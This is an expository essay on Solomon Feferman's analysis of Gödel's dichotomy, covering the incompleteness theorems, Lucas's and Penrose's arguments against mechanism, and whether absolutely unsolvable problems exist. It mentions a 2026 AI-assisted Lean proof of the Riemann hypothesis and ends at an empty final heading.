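# Feferman on Gödel's Dichotomy: Minds, Machines and Absolutely Unsolvable Problems

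## What did Gödel conclude about minds and machines in 1951, and does it follow?

The logician Kurt Gödel argued in 1951 that either the human mind can prove more than any computing machine, or there are problems about the whole numbers that no human proof could ever settle, or perhaps both. He drew this conclusion, known as Gödel's dichotomy, from the incompleteness theorems he had published twenty years earlier. Most writers call it "Gödel's disjunction". Barcsák (2025), in *The Ethics of Logic*, credits the word "dichotomy" to Solomon Feferman.

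Feferman (1928–2016) was a logician at Stanford and an editor of Gödel's *Collected Works*. According to *In Memoriam Solomon Feferman*, he showed in 1962 that one can reach every arithmetical truth by repeatedly extending a system with a principle stating that the system's theorems are true, provided one picks the right path of extensions. His paper "Are There Absolutely Unsolvable Problems? Gödel's Dichotomy" appeared in *Philosophia Mathematica* in 2006. He carried its analysis further in *Gödel, Nagel, Minds, and Machines* (2009) and in *Gödel's incompleteness theorems, free will and mathematical thought* (2011), which draws extensively on both earlier papers.

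### Formal systems, machines and the two theorems

A formal system consists of a language, some axioms and some rules of inference, all of which an algorithm can check. One such system, Peano arithmetic (PA), has axioms for addition and multiplication of whole numbers and for proof by induction. Another, ZFC, is the standard theory of sets and is strong enough to formalize nearly all present-day mathematics. A system is consistent if it proves no contradiction, and sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness is stronger, since a consistent system can still prove something false.

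A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited time and memory. Feferman explains why formal systems and Turing machines are equivalent as producers of theorems. If every finite sequence of sentences has a code number, a machine can run through the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, test whether each codes a correct proof in the system, and print the last line whenever it does. This produces a complete list of the system's theorems. Conversely, if the sentences a machine prints are treated as axioms, they and their logical consequences are the theorems of some formal system. So asking whether a machine could match a mathematician's output of theorems is the same as asking whether a formal system could.

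Let S be any consistent formal system that contains PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that some arithmetical sentence is true but has no proof in S. He built such a sentence, G, which amounts to the statement that G has no proof in S. His second theorem is that S does not prove Con(S), the arithmetical sentence expressing that S is consistent. The second theorem follows from the first because the reasoning behind the first is elementary enough to be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if Con(S), then G". Since S contains PA, if S proved Con(S), it would also prove G, which the first theorem rules out.

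Con(S) is the statement that no number codes a proof of a contradiction in S. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the same form. Each states that all numbers have some property, and a computation can check whether any given number has it. Logicians call such statements Π1 sentences. Gödel called questions of this kind diophantine problems, a term mathematicians now use more narrowly. If a Π1 sentence is false, a computation will find a counterexample, and PA can then prove the sentence false. Any Π1 sentence that PA can neither prove nor disprove is therefore true.

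### The Gibbs lecture

Gödel presented his conclusion on 26 December 1951 in the twenty-fifth Josiah Willard Gibbs Lecture, which he gave to the American Mathematical Society at Brown University. The lecture was titled *Some basic theorems on the foundations of mathematics and their philosophical implications*. He meant to publish the text but never did. It appeared in 1995, seventeen years after his death, in the third volume of his *Collected Works*.

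Gödel's argument depends on two senses of the word "mathematics". He used "objective mathematics" to mean all true mathematical propositions, and "subjective mathematics" to mean all those that humans can demonstrate. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, follows the lecture through three successive steps, each with a different claim.

The first step concerns objective mathematics alone. No formal system with correct axioms contains all of it, because such a system is consistent but cannot prove that it is. The second step concerns what a person can know. Nobody can consistently claim to perceive with mathematical certainty that a system's axioms and rules are correct, and also claim that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who perceives that the axioms are correct also perceives that they are consistent, which the system cannot prove. In the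 third step, Gödel concluded less than many later readers have wished. The theorems leave open the possibility that a single finite rule might produce everything humans can prove. If so, humans could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the rule produces is correct.

Gödel concluded from this that at least one of two things is true, and possibly both. The first is that mathematics is incompletable, in the sense that "its evident axioms can never be comprised in a finite rule", which he took to mean that the human mind, even in pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine". The second is that "there exist absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems", where "absolutely" means undecidable by any proof the mind can conceive, rather than only within one axiom system. Gödel called this dichotomy a "mathematically established fact" and thought that either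 alternative counted against materialism. He reasoned that if the mind surpasses every machine, it cannot be just the brain, which appears to be a finite machine made of neurons. He also reasoned that if there are mathematical truths beyond human proof, mathematics cannot be a human invention, since a creator would know all the properties of what he created.

Feferman finds plenty of evidence outside the lecture that Gödel believed the first alternative, chiefly in the conversations that the philosopher Hao Wang recorded and published in 1974 and 1996. In Wang's record, Gödel calls it "highly unlikely" that a theorem-proving computer is equivalent to mathematical intuition. He also expects that once logicians have resolved certain paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, "one would get a clear proof that mind is not machine". According to Wilfried Sieg, Gödel had already claimed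 in 1939 that machines could never replace mathematicians. Koellner adds that Gödel thought the second alternative false. The mathematician Roman Kossak writes that Gödel believed both, but this is hard to reconcile with Wang's records, and Koellner's account is better supported. Gödel said "either, or" because he had no proof of the alternative he believed. In footnotes, he even allowed that brain science might one day show that the mind is a machine.

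### From the theorems to the dichotomy

Gödel gave hardly more than a sentence of argument, and Feferman fills it in. Suppose the first alternative fails, so that some machine matches the mind.

1. Then the sentences that humans can prove are exactly the theorems of some formal system S, and S contains PA, because humans accept PA.
2. If S is consistent, Con(S) is true.
3. By the second incompleteness theorem, S does not prove Con(S).
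4. So no human can prove Con(S), although it is true and has the form of a diophantine problem.

Suppose the system is ZFC, so that the arithmetical sentences humans could prove with unlimited time are exactly those that ZFC proves. If ZFC is consistent, then no number codes a ZFC proof of a contradiction, so Con(ZFC) is true. A mathematician could check any given number and thereby prove that it doesn't code such a proof. But no human could prove that this holds for every number, because a consistent ZFC can't prove Con(ZFC).

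One may object that mathematicians do know ZFC to be consistent. If so, ZFC was the wrong system, since humans can prove at least one thing that it cannot, but the argument can be repeated for ZFC with Con(ZFC) added as an axiom, which cannot prove its own consistency either. The objection's premise is also open to doubt. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, proposes ZFC as a serious candidate for the system that matches what humans can establish with certainty about diophantine problems. He is as confident that ZFC is consistent as that the sun will rise tomorrow, and for a similar reason. The best mathematicians have worked with it for a century without finding a contradiction, which is good evidence but not a proof.

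The argument is conditional and does not specify S, so it provides no actual example of an absolutely unsolvable problem. If the mind is a machine, the consistency of that machine's system is such a problem, but nobody can write it down without a description of the system.

Feferman points out that the argument tacitly assumes human mathematics is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so if human mathematics contained a contradiction, a trivial machine that prints every sentence would match it, and no problem would be absolutely unsolvable. He also notes that the second incompleteness theorem applies only if humans have accepted PA or some comparable arithmetic. Assuming this is more modest than assuming consistency. Avron repeats the logician Martin Davis's reminder that Frege, Church, Quine and Rosser all proposed serious systems of logic that turned out to be inconsistent,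 and that they did not detect the inconsistency by insight.

There is also a gap at step 4. A problem is absolutely unsolvable only if humans can neither prove nor disprove the sentence. The second theorem shows that a consistent S cannot prove Con(S), but neither the theorem nor the consistency of S guarantees that S cannot prove the negation. For example, adding the negation of Con(S) as an axiom to a consistent S gives a new system S′. S′ is also consistent, because adding the negation of a sentence that a system cannot prove never produces a contradiction. Yet S′ proves that S is inconsistent, and since every proof in S is also a proof in S′, it proves that S′ is inconsistent too. This conclusion is false, so S′ is unsound even though it is consistent. If human mathematics were like S′, humans would have settled the question of their own consistency wrongly, and Con(S′) would not be an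 absolutely unsolvable problem.

One of two ways to close the gap is to assume soundness. If humans prove only truths, they cannot prove the negation of a true sentence, and Con(S) is then undecidable, as required. Feferman observes that Gödel apparently assumed soundness, and Koellner assumes it throughout. Feferman adds that Gödel's argument needs only the weaker assumption of consistency. That is enough for the dichotomy, but not if the unsolvable problem has to be Con(S), the sentence Feferman names.

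The other way is to change the sentence. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser improved the first theorem so that consistency is enough, as Raatikainen notes in *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Rosser's sentence R, which the course notes *First Incompleteness Theorem* write out in symbols, comes to this: for every proof of R in S, there is a proof of not-R with a smaller code number. In symbols,

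R ↔ ∀y (y codes a proof of R → ∃z < y (z codes a proof of not-R)).

Suppose that S is consistent and proves R, and let y be the code of the proof. Then S has no proof of not-R, so none with a code below y. S can verify this by a finite check, and it implies that R is false. So S also proves not-R, a contradiction. Suppose instead that S proves not-R, with a proof coded by z. Then no number up to z codes a proof of R, and S can verify this too. S can therefore prove that every proof of R has a larger code than some proof of not-R, which is R itself. So S proves R, again a contradiction. Hence S proves neither R nor not-R. R is true because it is a claim about all proofs of R, and there are none. It is also a Π1 sentence, since the search for z is bounded by y. If a consistent machine matches the human mind, the machine's Rosser sentence is therefore an absolutely unsolvable diophantine problem,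 and the argument doesn't need to assume that everything humans prove is true.

Rosser's sentence also helps justify Gödel's word "surpasses". The denial of "some machine matches the mind" is only "no machine matches it", which could hold even if the mind proved less than some machine. But suppose that some consistent system containing PA proves everything humans can prove, and more. The system cannot decide its Rosser sentence, so humans cannot decide it either. Therefore, either for every such system humans can prove something it cannot, or there are absolutely unsolvable problems, which is the dichotomy in the strong wording.

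### Is it a mathematically established fact?

The reasoning so far is ordinary logic, but a theorem needs definite terms, and "whatever the human mind can prove" may not be one. George Boolos, who wrote the introduction to the lecture for the *Collected Works*, objected that it is "certainly not obvious what it means" to call the human mind, or even one person's mind, a Turing machine. In the 2006 paper, as Avron quotes it, Feferman similarly doubted that mathematicians would ascribe "mathematical clarity" to the concept of the human mind.

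The most careful reply is to stop trying to define the term and lay down rules for it instead. Geometers do the same with "point". The logician William Reinhardt did this in the 1980s using epistemic arithmetic, which is PA with an added operator K, where Kφ means that φ is knowable by an idealised mathematician, or absolutely provable. Koellner sets out four principles:

- K holds of every truth of elementary logic.
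- If K holds of "φ implies ψ" and of φ, it holds of ψ.
- If Kφ, then φ is true.
- If Kφ, then K holds of Kφ as well.

The axioms of arithmetic and these four principles are knowable. Adding Alfred Tarski's standard axioms for truth gives a system that Koellner calls EAT, in which one can state the dichotomy exactly: either no formal system has as its theorems just the knowable arithmetical sentences, or there is a true arithmetical sentence such that neither it nor its negation is knowable. Reinhardt proved this in EAT. The proof follows the soundness version of the argument above. If some system's theorems were exactly the knowable sentences, the third principle would make the system sound, and the statement of its consistency would be true but neither provable nor refutable in the system.

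Koellner concludes that Gödel's phrase is justified, "in some sense at least". The qualification is needed because Reinhardt's theorem holds of anything that obeys the rules for K, and those rules are demanding. The first implies that the idealised mind knows logical truths with more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner grants all this deliberately, out of charity towards those who believe in the first alternative, and says he is sceptical of the terms of the whole debate. Boolos's question now becomes whether anything about human beings corresponds to K, and no proof inside EAT bears on that.

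Avron thinks that nothing follows, and he rejects the dichotomy outright. He grants that it has a purely mathematical core, which is that any set of arithmetical sentences either is not the set of all the true ones or is not the set of theorems of any formal system. This follows at once from Tarski's proof that no formula of arithmetic defines arithmetical truth. Getting from there to Gödel's claim requires replacing "any set" with "everything humans can demonstrate", which is legitimate only if those words pick out a set, and whether they do is not a mathematical question.

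He gives several reasons to think they do not. Mathematicians disagree about which axioms are evident. One may see that a strong axiom of infinity is true, and hence that ZFC together with that axiom is consistent, while another does not. They can then prove different Π1 sentences, a difference that is lost when we speak of "the" human mind. (Gödel told Wang that he meant an individual mind with an unlimited lifespan, not the collective mind of the species, but this leaves open whose mind.) Certainty also comes in degrees. Some mathematicians trust only reasoning about finite objects, some go as far as ZFC, and some go well beyond it, so "humanly provable" means something different for each group. Gödel foresaw this sort of disagreement and held that the various schools would all accept the dichotomy but differ over which alternative is true. Avron replies that they would be accepting different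 theses stated in the same words.

Avron also holds that minds change, so we can speak only of what Gödel could prove at a certain age. If someone learns, from experiments or from his creator, that what he could have proved last year coincides with the theorems of some system, he can now accept that system's Gödel sentence, which he could not have proved last year. This example is weaker than the others because the person has gained outside information, while Gödel's dichotomy is about proof.

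The argument from disagreement is much better, but it does not establish everything Avron wants. Suppose that "humanly provable" is vague and can be made precise in many ways. The dichotomy is still true on every reading that yields a consistent set of sentences including PA, because the argument from Rosser's sentence applies to any such set. The vagueness does undermine Gödel's use of the dichotomy, because the first alternative may hold on one reading and fail on another, in which case neither alternative states a single fact about the human mind. His step from the first alternative to the falsity of materialism is even weaker. As Avron points out, it requires that a Turing machine can do whatever a physical device such as a brain can do. The evidence that Turing correctly analysed what an algorithm is does not establish this.

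Avron counts Feferman among those who did not accept Gödel's proof, but Feferman's 2011 chapter takes a milder position. Feferman goes through the inference from the mind being mechanical to Con(S) being unprovable, supplies the missing premise about consistency, and does not dispute the inference. He objects to how much one has to idealise both the mind and the machine before the inference applies to anything.

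## Do the incompleteness theorems show that the mind is not a machine?

Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, but he had no proof. The incompleteness theorems let a mathematician go beyond a formal system once he knows that the system is consistent. They don't establish the first alternative outright, because they don't exclude a system that can prove everything humans can but whose consistency no human can prove. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed to have refuted mechanism, and the physicist Roger Penrose also argued against it in books published in 1989 and 1994.

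### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, argued as follows:

1. Suppose that some machine is a complete model of the mind. It must then be able to produce truths of arithmetic, because minds can.
2. A machine has finitely many starting assumptions and types of operation. If we write these down as axioms and rules of inference, whatever the machine produces as true is a theorem of a formal system.
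3. That system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. Any rational being can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true.
5. So a mind can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not a complete model of the mind.
6. The same reasoning applies to every machine, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Lucas claims only that minds differ from machines in this one respect, not that they are better in general. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist names a machine and Lucas answers with its Gödel sentence. If the mechanist adds that sentence as an axiom, the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. A machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences by a fixed rule also has a Gödel sentence, since its outputs are still the theorems of a formal system. Alan Turing had objected in 1950 that a person can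 beat only one machine at a time. Lucas replies that this is enough, because mechanism requires a single machine that can do everything the mind can. He is right about this, provided that step 4 holds.

### Does the mind know that the machine is consistent?

The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Paul Benacerraf objected to step 4. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including its Gödel sentence, which is then false. Gödel's reasoning therefore shows only that if the system is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove that conditional too. As Lucas recounts in *Minds, Machines and Gödel: a Retrospect* (2003), Putnam accused him of confusing "I can see that if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true" with "if the machine is consistent, I can see that its Gödel sentence is true". Lucas needs the second claim, which requires knowing that the machine is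 consistent.

It can be very hard to know whether a formal system is consistent. Koellner takes PA and adds as an axiom the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The logician Georg Kreisel had shown that the hypothesis can be stated as a Π1 sentence, so the enlarged system is consistent if and only if the hypothesis is true. When Koellner wrote in 2018, nobody knew whether it was true, and understanding Gödel's theorem did not help anyone find out. Lucas's argument requires the mind to recognise consistency in every case. Koellner points out that this ability would amount to an oracle for all Π1 truths. No machine has such an oracle, so an argument that starts by assuming the mind has one already assumes that the mind is not a machine.

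Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, takes a theorem from Stanisław Krajewski which shows that Lucas ends up with an inconsistent set of sentences if he doesn't first separate the consistent machines from the inconsistent ones. Suppose that a mechanical procedure, such as Gödel's construction, gives for every consistent machine a sentence that the machine does not produce. Let A be the set of all the sentences the procedure gives. Some machine lists A together with its logical consequences. If A were consistent, the procedure would give a sentence missing from that list. But every sentence the procedure gives is in A, so A is inconsistent. Gödel's construction also works on inconsistent machines, and there it gives false sentences. Lucas must leave those machines out, but no algorithm can separate them from the consistent ones. He could say that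 he separates them by a non-mechanical insight, but whether humans have such an insight is the point in dispute.

### Lucas's two replies

Lucas had anticipated the objection in 1961. He grants that people contradict themselves, but he regards their contradictions as mistakes rather than settled policies. An inconsistent formal system proves everything, while people reject some statements and withdraw a claim when they find it leads to a contradiction. He also considers a machine that contains a contradiction but has a rule to keep it from showing, such as rejecting the longer of any two conflicting proofs. Lucas answers that this machine would be irrational, because it would use a rule of inference on one occasion and refuse it on another merely to avoid a contradiction. By the second incompleteness theorem, a machine cannot prove its own consistency, but Lucas holds that a mind that is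 not a machine may assert its own consistency on informal grounds. In his view, we have to assume that we are consistent to think at all, and we can resolve to remove any contradiction we discover.

This makes it reasonable to believe that one is consistent, but Lucas's argument requires more than reasonable belief. A resolution to remove contradictions helps only with those that somebody notices. Feferman asks whether even a mathematician who could correct all his errors would know with mathematical certainty that he was consistent. If the mind is a machine, the second theorem applies to it, so Lucas can exempt the mind only by assuming that it isn't a machine. Even someone certain of his own consistency could not infer that a given machine is consistent without also knowing that the machine matches him.

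In his retrospect, Lucas argues that a mechanist who seriously proposes a machine as a model of the mind should be able to say whether it is consistent. If it is inconsistent, it is not a plausible model. If the mechanist says it is consistent, the mind can take the mechanist's word for this and conclude that the Gödel sentence is true. Lucas reduces the matter to whether the machine would affirm its Gödel sentence. It is inconsistent if it would, and consistent if it wouldn't, since there is then something it cannot prove.

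This reply has some force against a mechanist who names a machine and asserts that it is consistent. Even then, the comparison is unfair to the machine, because the mind can derive the Gödel sentence only after being given the premise that the machine is consistent, and the machine could derive it from the same premise. Lucas would call the machine with the extra premise a new machine, but the mind has also gained a premise that it had not proved.

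The reply fails against a mechanist who doesn't specify a machine. Benacerraf suggested that the mechanist could offer a black box and claim that it represents the mind, without revealing its program. Lucas calls this position "vacuous", but "some machine matches the mind" is a definite claim that could be true even if nobody ever found the machine.

### The empirical defence

In a footnote to his lecture, Gödel described how people might come to know that such a claim is true. Brain physiology could advance enough for them to know "with empirical certainty" that the brain explains all mental phenomena and is a Turing machine. They would also know the precise structure and functioning of the part that does mathematics. Kreisel similarly held in 1972 that we cannot have mathematical evidence that a particular formal system captures all correct mathematical reasoning, but that we might have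 other kinds of evidence. Feferman calls this possibility the mechanist's "empirical defense".

Suppose neuroscientists established that a system F proves exactly what humans can prove. People who believe that humans are consistent would then have good reason to believe that F is consistent, and hence that its Gödel sentence is true. But because their reason would be a fact about brains, nobody would have proved the Gödel sentence, and humans could still prove only what F proves.

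Feferman adds that the evidence need not identify F. He presumes that we already have fully convincing evidence that neurology and physics can explain human hearing and vision, although nobody will ever fully describe how they work. A mechanist who relies on such evidence can refuse to vouch for any particular machine. Feferman therefore thinks the defence blocks every Gödelian refutation offered so far. These refutations all concern what one can prove about a specified system, and the mechanist has neither specified a system nor claimed a proof.

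The defence depends on a sharp distinction between proof and other evidence, which mathematicians do not always make. Part of their confidence in ZFC comes from a century of work without a contradiction. If they may adopt new axioms on such evidence, they could also adopt F's Gödel sentence, and F would no longer match what they accept. The mechanist can answer that Gödel's dichotomy is about what humans can demonstrate, and that evidence from brain science is not a demonstration. The defence protects mechanism from refutation but gives no reason to think it is true.

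### Knowing that one is a machine, but not which

William Reinhardt's epistemic arithmetic, the system EAT in which K stands for what an idealised mathematician can know, allows a more exact answer. Write Fₑ for the output of machine number e. Koellner follows Reinhardt in separating three claims:

- Some machine matches the mind: ∃e (K = Fₑ).
- The mind can know that some machine matches it: K∃e (K = Fₑ).
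- There is a particular machine that the mind can know to match it: ∃e K(K = Fₑ).

Reinhardt showed that EAT refutes the claim about a particular machine. Suppose the mind knows that a certain machine matches it. The mind also knows that whatever it knows is true, so it knows that everything the machine produces is true, and hence that the machine is consistent. Since the machine matches the mind, the machine must produce the statement of its own consistency, which is impossible by the second incompleteness theorem.

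The other two claims are consistent with EAT. Reinhardt proved this for the claim that some machine matches the mind. He conjectured it for the claim that the mind also knows this, and Timothy Carlson proved the conjecture in 2000. An idealised mathematician could therefore know that some machine matches their mind but be unable to know which, just as someone can know that one ticket in a lottery will win but not which one. So no argument from the principles of EAT refutes mechanism, and Koellner thinks that these principles cover every assumption that Lucas, and Penrose in his early work, made explicit. A successful argument would need stronger principles or a different framework.

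### Penrose and knowably sound algorithms

The more modest of the two arguments in Penrose's *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths by following an algorithm that they can know to be sound. Let C_q(n) be the computation that Turing machine number q performs on the number n. Let A be a procedure that is sound, meaning that if A halts on the pair (q, n), then C_q(n) never halts. Running A on (n, n) is a computation on n, so some machine, number k, performs it. C_k(k) is then the same computation as A(k, k). If this computation halted, the soundness of A would imply that it never halts, so it never halts. Anyone who knows that A is sound therefore knows that C_k(k) never halts, but A cannot establish this because A(k, k) does not halt.

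Koellner observes that this is a version of Gödel's own claim that nobody can know a system to be correct and also hold that it contains all of mathematics. EAT proves this version, but the result excludes only algorithms that mathematicians can know to be sound. They might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

Feferman reviewed the book in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* (*PSYCHE*, May 1995). He was convinced that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen this conviction. He also found many technical errors. Penrose sometimes uses "sound" to mean that a system's Π1 theorems are true, which is equivalent to consistency, and sometimes to mean that all its arithmetical theorems are true, a much stronger condition. Penrose attributes Gödel's second theorem to Rosser, and one of Turing's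 results to Feferman. He also wrongly states that a consistent system remains consistent when the statement of its consistency is added as an axiom.

Feferman gives a counterexample to that last claim. Let F be PA with the negation of Con(PA) as an extra axiom. Like the system S′ in the previous section, F is consistent but proves a falsehood, namely that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Adding Con(F), which is true, makes the system inconsistent. F contains PA, so if F is consistent then PA is too, and the new system proves Con(PA), but the negation of Con(PA) is already one of its axioms.

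The example also affects Lucas's game, in which the mechanist keeps adding Gödel sentences and Lucas keeps finding new ones. Cheng calls it an illusion that the game can go on forever with any consistent system. It can if the system is 1-consistent, meaning that it never proves that a number with some checkable property exists while also proving of each number in turn that it lacks the property. PA with the negation of Con(PA) is not 1-consistent. So knowing that the first machine is consistent doesn't entitle Lucas to assert the Gödel sentence of the next one.

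Feferman did not think the errors alone undermined Penrose's conclusions. Penrose's case rests on the fact that a consistent system does not prove its Gödel sentence, and he could correct the errors without changing that basis. Feferman objected to the case itself, especially its Platonism, the view that mathematics describes objects that exist independently of us. Penrose held that mathematicians know a system is sound because they understand what it is about and see that its axioms are true.

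Feferman replied that there are other ways to recognise that a Gödel sentence is true. Proof theorists can reduce the consistency of one system to that of another that they have better reasons to accept. He wrote that a system reducible to PA in this way appears to be enough for all the mathematics that science uses. He also doubted that the axioms of set theory have a definite intended meaning, since even the totality of sets of whole numbers is problematic. Gödel himself said in a lecture in the 1930s that these axioms presuppose a Platonism that "cannot satisfy any critical mind".

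Only the doubts about set theory help the mechanist, because they leave fewer systems that anyone can claim to know are sound. Someone who establishes the consistency of F by a reduction has still gone beyond F, but the reductions undermine Penrose's account of how mathematicians establish consistency.

### Penrose's second argument

Penrose's other argument is meant to work even if we cannot know which machine we are. Stern reconstructs it in *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox* from a summary Penrose published in 1996. The argument is easiest to follow in the first person, where "I am F" means that F proves exactly what I can prove.

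1. Suppose that I am F. Whatever I can prove is true, so F is sound.
2. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On my supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ does not prove it.
4. I have now proved that if I am F, then the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. If I am F, then F proves this conditional too. F′ has "I am F" as an axiom, so F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. This contradicts step 3.
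6. So I am not F, whatever system F may be.

The argument does not require anyone to identify F or check that it is consistent. It relies on two principles about human provability, that whatever I can prove is true, and that once I have proved something, I may conclude that I can prove it. Both seem harmless, but John Myhill and Richard Montague showed in the 1960s that they are jointly inconsistent if they apply to all sentences, including sentences about what I can prove. Let δ be a sentence equivalent to "I cannot prove δ". If I can prove δ, then δ is true, so I cannot prove it. Hence I cannot prove δ. But this is equivalent to δ, so I have proved δ, and by the second principle I can prove it, which is a contradiction. Since anything follows from a contradiction, the two principles also imply that I am a machine.

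According to Stern, the philosophers David Chalmers and Stewart Shapiro had already noticed the inconsistency. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, adds that the usual ways of restricting the principles either invalidate Penrose's reasoning or require assumptions that a mechanist can reject. Per Lindström criticised Penrose's argument in papers of 2001 and 2006. One natural restriction is to apply the principles only to arithmetical sentences, but the argument needs "I am F", which is not arithmetical. EAT avoids the paradox because its grammar does not allow a sentence like δ, but Penrose's conclusion does not follow in EAT, which is consistent with mechanism.

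Penrose replied to his critics in *PSYCHE* in 1996, arguing that because mathematicians trace and correct their errors, it is reasonable to treat an idealised mathematician as consistent. He also accepted that such a mathematician can perceive his own soundness. The point about correcting errors answers the objection that people make mistakes, but it does not remove the paradox, which arises for a mathematician who makes no mistakes. Penrose was still defending the argument in April 2006, in a lecture in Vienna for Gödel's centenary.

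Gödel had expected that solving paradoxes of this kind would lead to a proof that the mind is not a machine. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, tested this idea with a system called DTK, which extends a theory of truth that Feferman published in 2008. Truth in DTK is "type-free", meaning that the word "true" can apply to sentences that contain it. To prevent paradox, DTK separates determinate sentences, which are true or false, from indeterminate ones such as "this sentence is not true". Given a proof of a sentence, one may infer that it is true, or that humans can know it, only if the sentence is determinate. Koellner found that Penrose's argument violates this restriction and is invalid in DTK. DTK proves Gödel's dichotomy but can neither prove nor refute either alternative, even when its principles about provability are strengthened.

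Stern shows that one can refute mechanism in some theories of truth other than DTK. His example uses the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". Classical logic proves that either the liar sentence or its negation holds. If I am a classical formal system and everything I can prove is true, this disjunction is true. In the theories Stern considers, a disjunction is true only if one of its parts is true, but neither the liar sentence nor its negation is true. So I am not such a system. Stern does not find this convincing, because it exploits a pathological feature of the theories. The reasoning does not depend on any limit of machines, and it would also rule out a non-mechanical mind that accepts classical logic for every sentence.

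Antonella Corradini and Sergio Galvan defend part of Penrose's argument in *Analysis of Penrose's Second Argument Formalised in DTK System* (2022). They argue that the two steps Koellner rejects are legitimate if one interprets the relevant formulas as being about arithmetical sentences only. In *A Note on Gödel's First Disjunct Formalised in DTK System* (2024), they conclude from this that if a system matches the mind on all arithmetical sentences, humans can know some determinate sentence outside arithmetic that the system cannot prove, so no system matches the mind both within arithmetic and outside it. But they grant that a machine might equal or surpass humans in arithmetic, and they prove that if it surpasses them, humans cannot know that it is consistent. Since Gödel's diophantine problems all belong to arithmetic, this result leaves open whether a machine could settle every such problem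 that humans can.

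## Are there absolutely unsolvable problems?

Gödel's second alternative is that some diophantine problems cannot be settled by any proof a human could conceive. Feferman took the title of his 2006 paper from the question of whether such problems exist. The argument from Rosser's sentence shows that they do if a consistent machine matches the mind. They could also exist if mechanism is false, because a mind that no machine can match might still be unable to prove some truths.

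### Undecidable in one system, or in all

A sentence that one system cannot decide may be easy to prove in another. PA cannot prove Con(PA), but ZFC can, by constructing the whole numbers as sets and showing that PA's axioms are true of them. Koellner (2010), in *On the question of absolute undecidability*, defines an absolutely unsolvable problem as one that is undecidable relative to any set of justified axioms. He notes that Gödel soon pointed out that his 1931 theorems provide no example. The theorems therefore did not undermine David Hilbert's conviction that every precise mathematical question has an answer that mathematicians can discover.

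Mathematicians have often proved that a specified method cannot do something. For example, no ruler-and-compass construction squares the circle, and no algorithm can tell which computations eventually halt. But absolute unsolvability concerns any proof the mind can conceive, which is not a specified method. In his 2011 chapter, Feferman calls it "hubris to think that by mathematics alone we can determine" what mathematicians can and cannot do in general.

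### Why nobody can prove an example

An absolutely unsolvable diophantine sentence must be true. If it were false, a computation would find a counterexample, which would disprove it, but an absolutely unsolvable sentence has no disproof.

Now suppose that a mathematician proves that φ is absolutely unsolvable. By adding the reasoning of the last paragraph, they obtain a proof of φ, so φ is not unsolvable after all. In Reinhardt's notation, where Kφ means that an idealised mathematician can know φ, the argument is as follows:

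1. Suppose that K(not-Kφ and not-K(not-φ)), which means that the mathematician can know that φ is absolutely unsolvable.
2. The mathematician also knows that absolutely unsolvable diophantine sentences are true. So Kφ.
3. Whatever the mathematician can know is true, so step 1 implies not-Kφ, which contradicts step 2.

If humans prove only truths, nobody can prove of any particular diophantine problem that it is absolutely unsolvable. But someone might still prove that there are such problems. Timothy Carlson showed that an idealised mathematician could consistently know that some machine matches them without being able to know which machine. This mathematician would also know that there is an absolutely unsolvable problem, but could not identify it. So the second alternative could be known to be true even if no particular problem could be proved absolutely unsolvable.

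Solving a problem is enough to show that it is not absolutely unsolvable. This is one reason evidence about particular problems tends to favour the optimist.

The argument depends on the form of the sentence. The claim that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2 is not diophantine as it stands. If it were false, there would be a last pair, but listing pairs could never show that a given pair was the last. So a proof that humans can never settle the claim would not automatically show whether it is true.

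### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a diophantine problem, and it was open for 167 years. The prime number theorem gives an estimate of how many primes lie below a given number. According to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026), the hypothesis puts a much tighter bound on how far the estimate can stray from the actual count. When the bound is explicit, a computation can check it for any given number. While the problem was open, a pessimist could have suspected that it was absolutely unsolvable, but nobody could have proved it unsolvable, because that proof would also have established the hypothesis.

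On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof is correct, that it proves exactly the hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, and that several independent checking programs accept it. Two of these programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That guarantee has to rely on assumptions from outside Lean's logic, in this case set theory, because by the second incompleteness theorem Lean's logic cannot prove its own consistency.

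Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. So the problem was hard, but solving it did not require a new axiom. The mind can also conceive the proof in Gödel's sense, because he had in mind a mathematician with unlimited time, who could check all 17 million lines one at a time. The case shows that a long failure to solve a problem is weak evidence that it is absolutely unsolvable, but not that every diophantine problem can be solved.

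### Gödel's optimism

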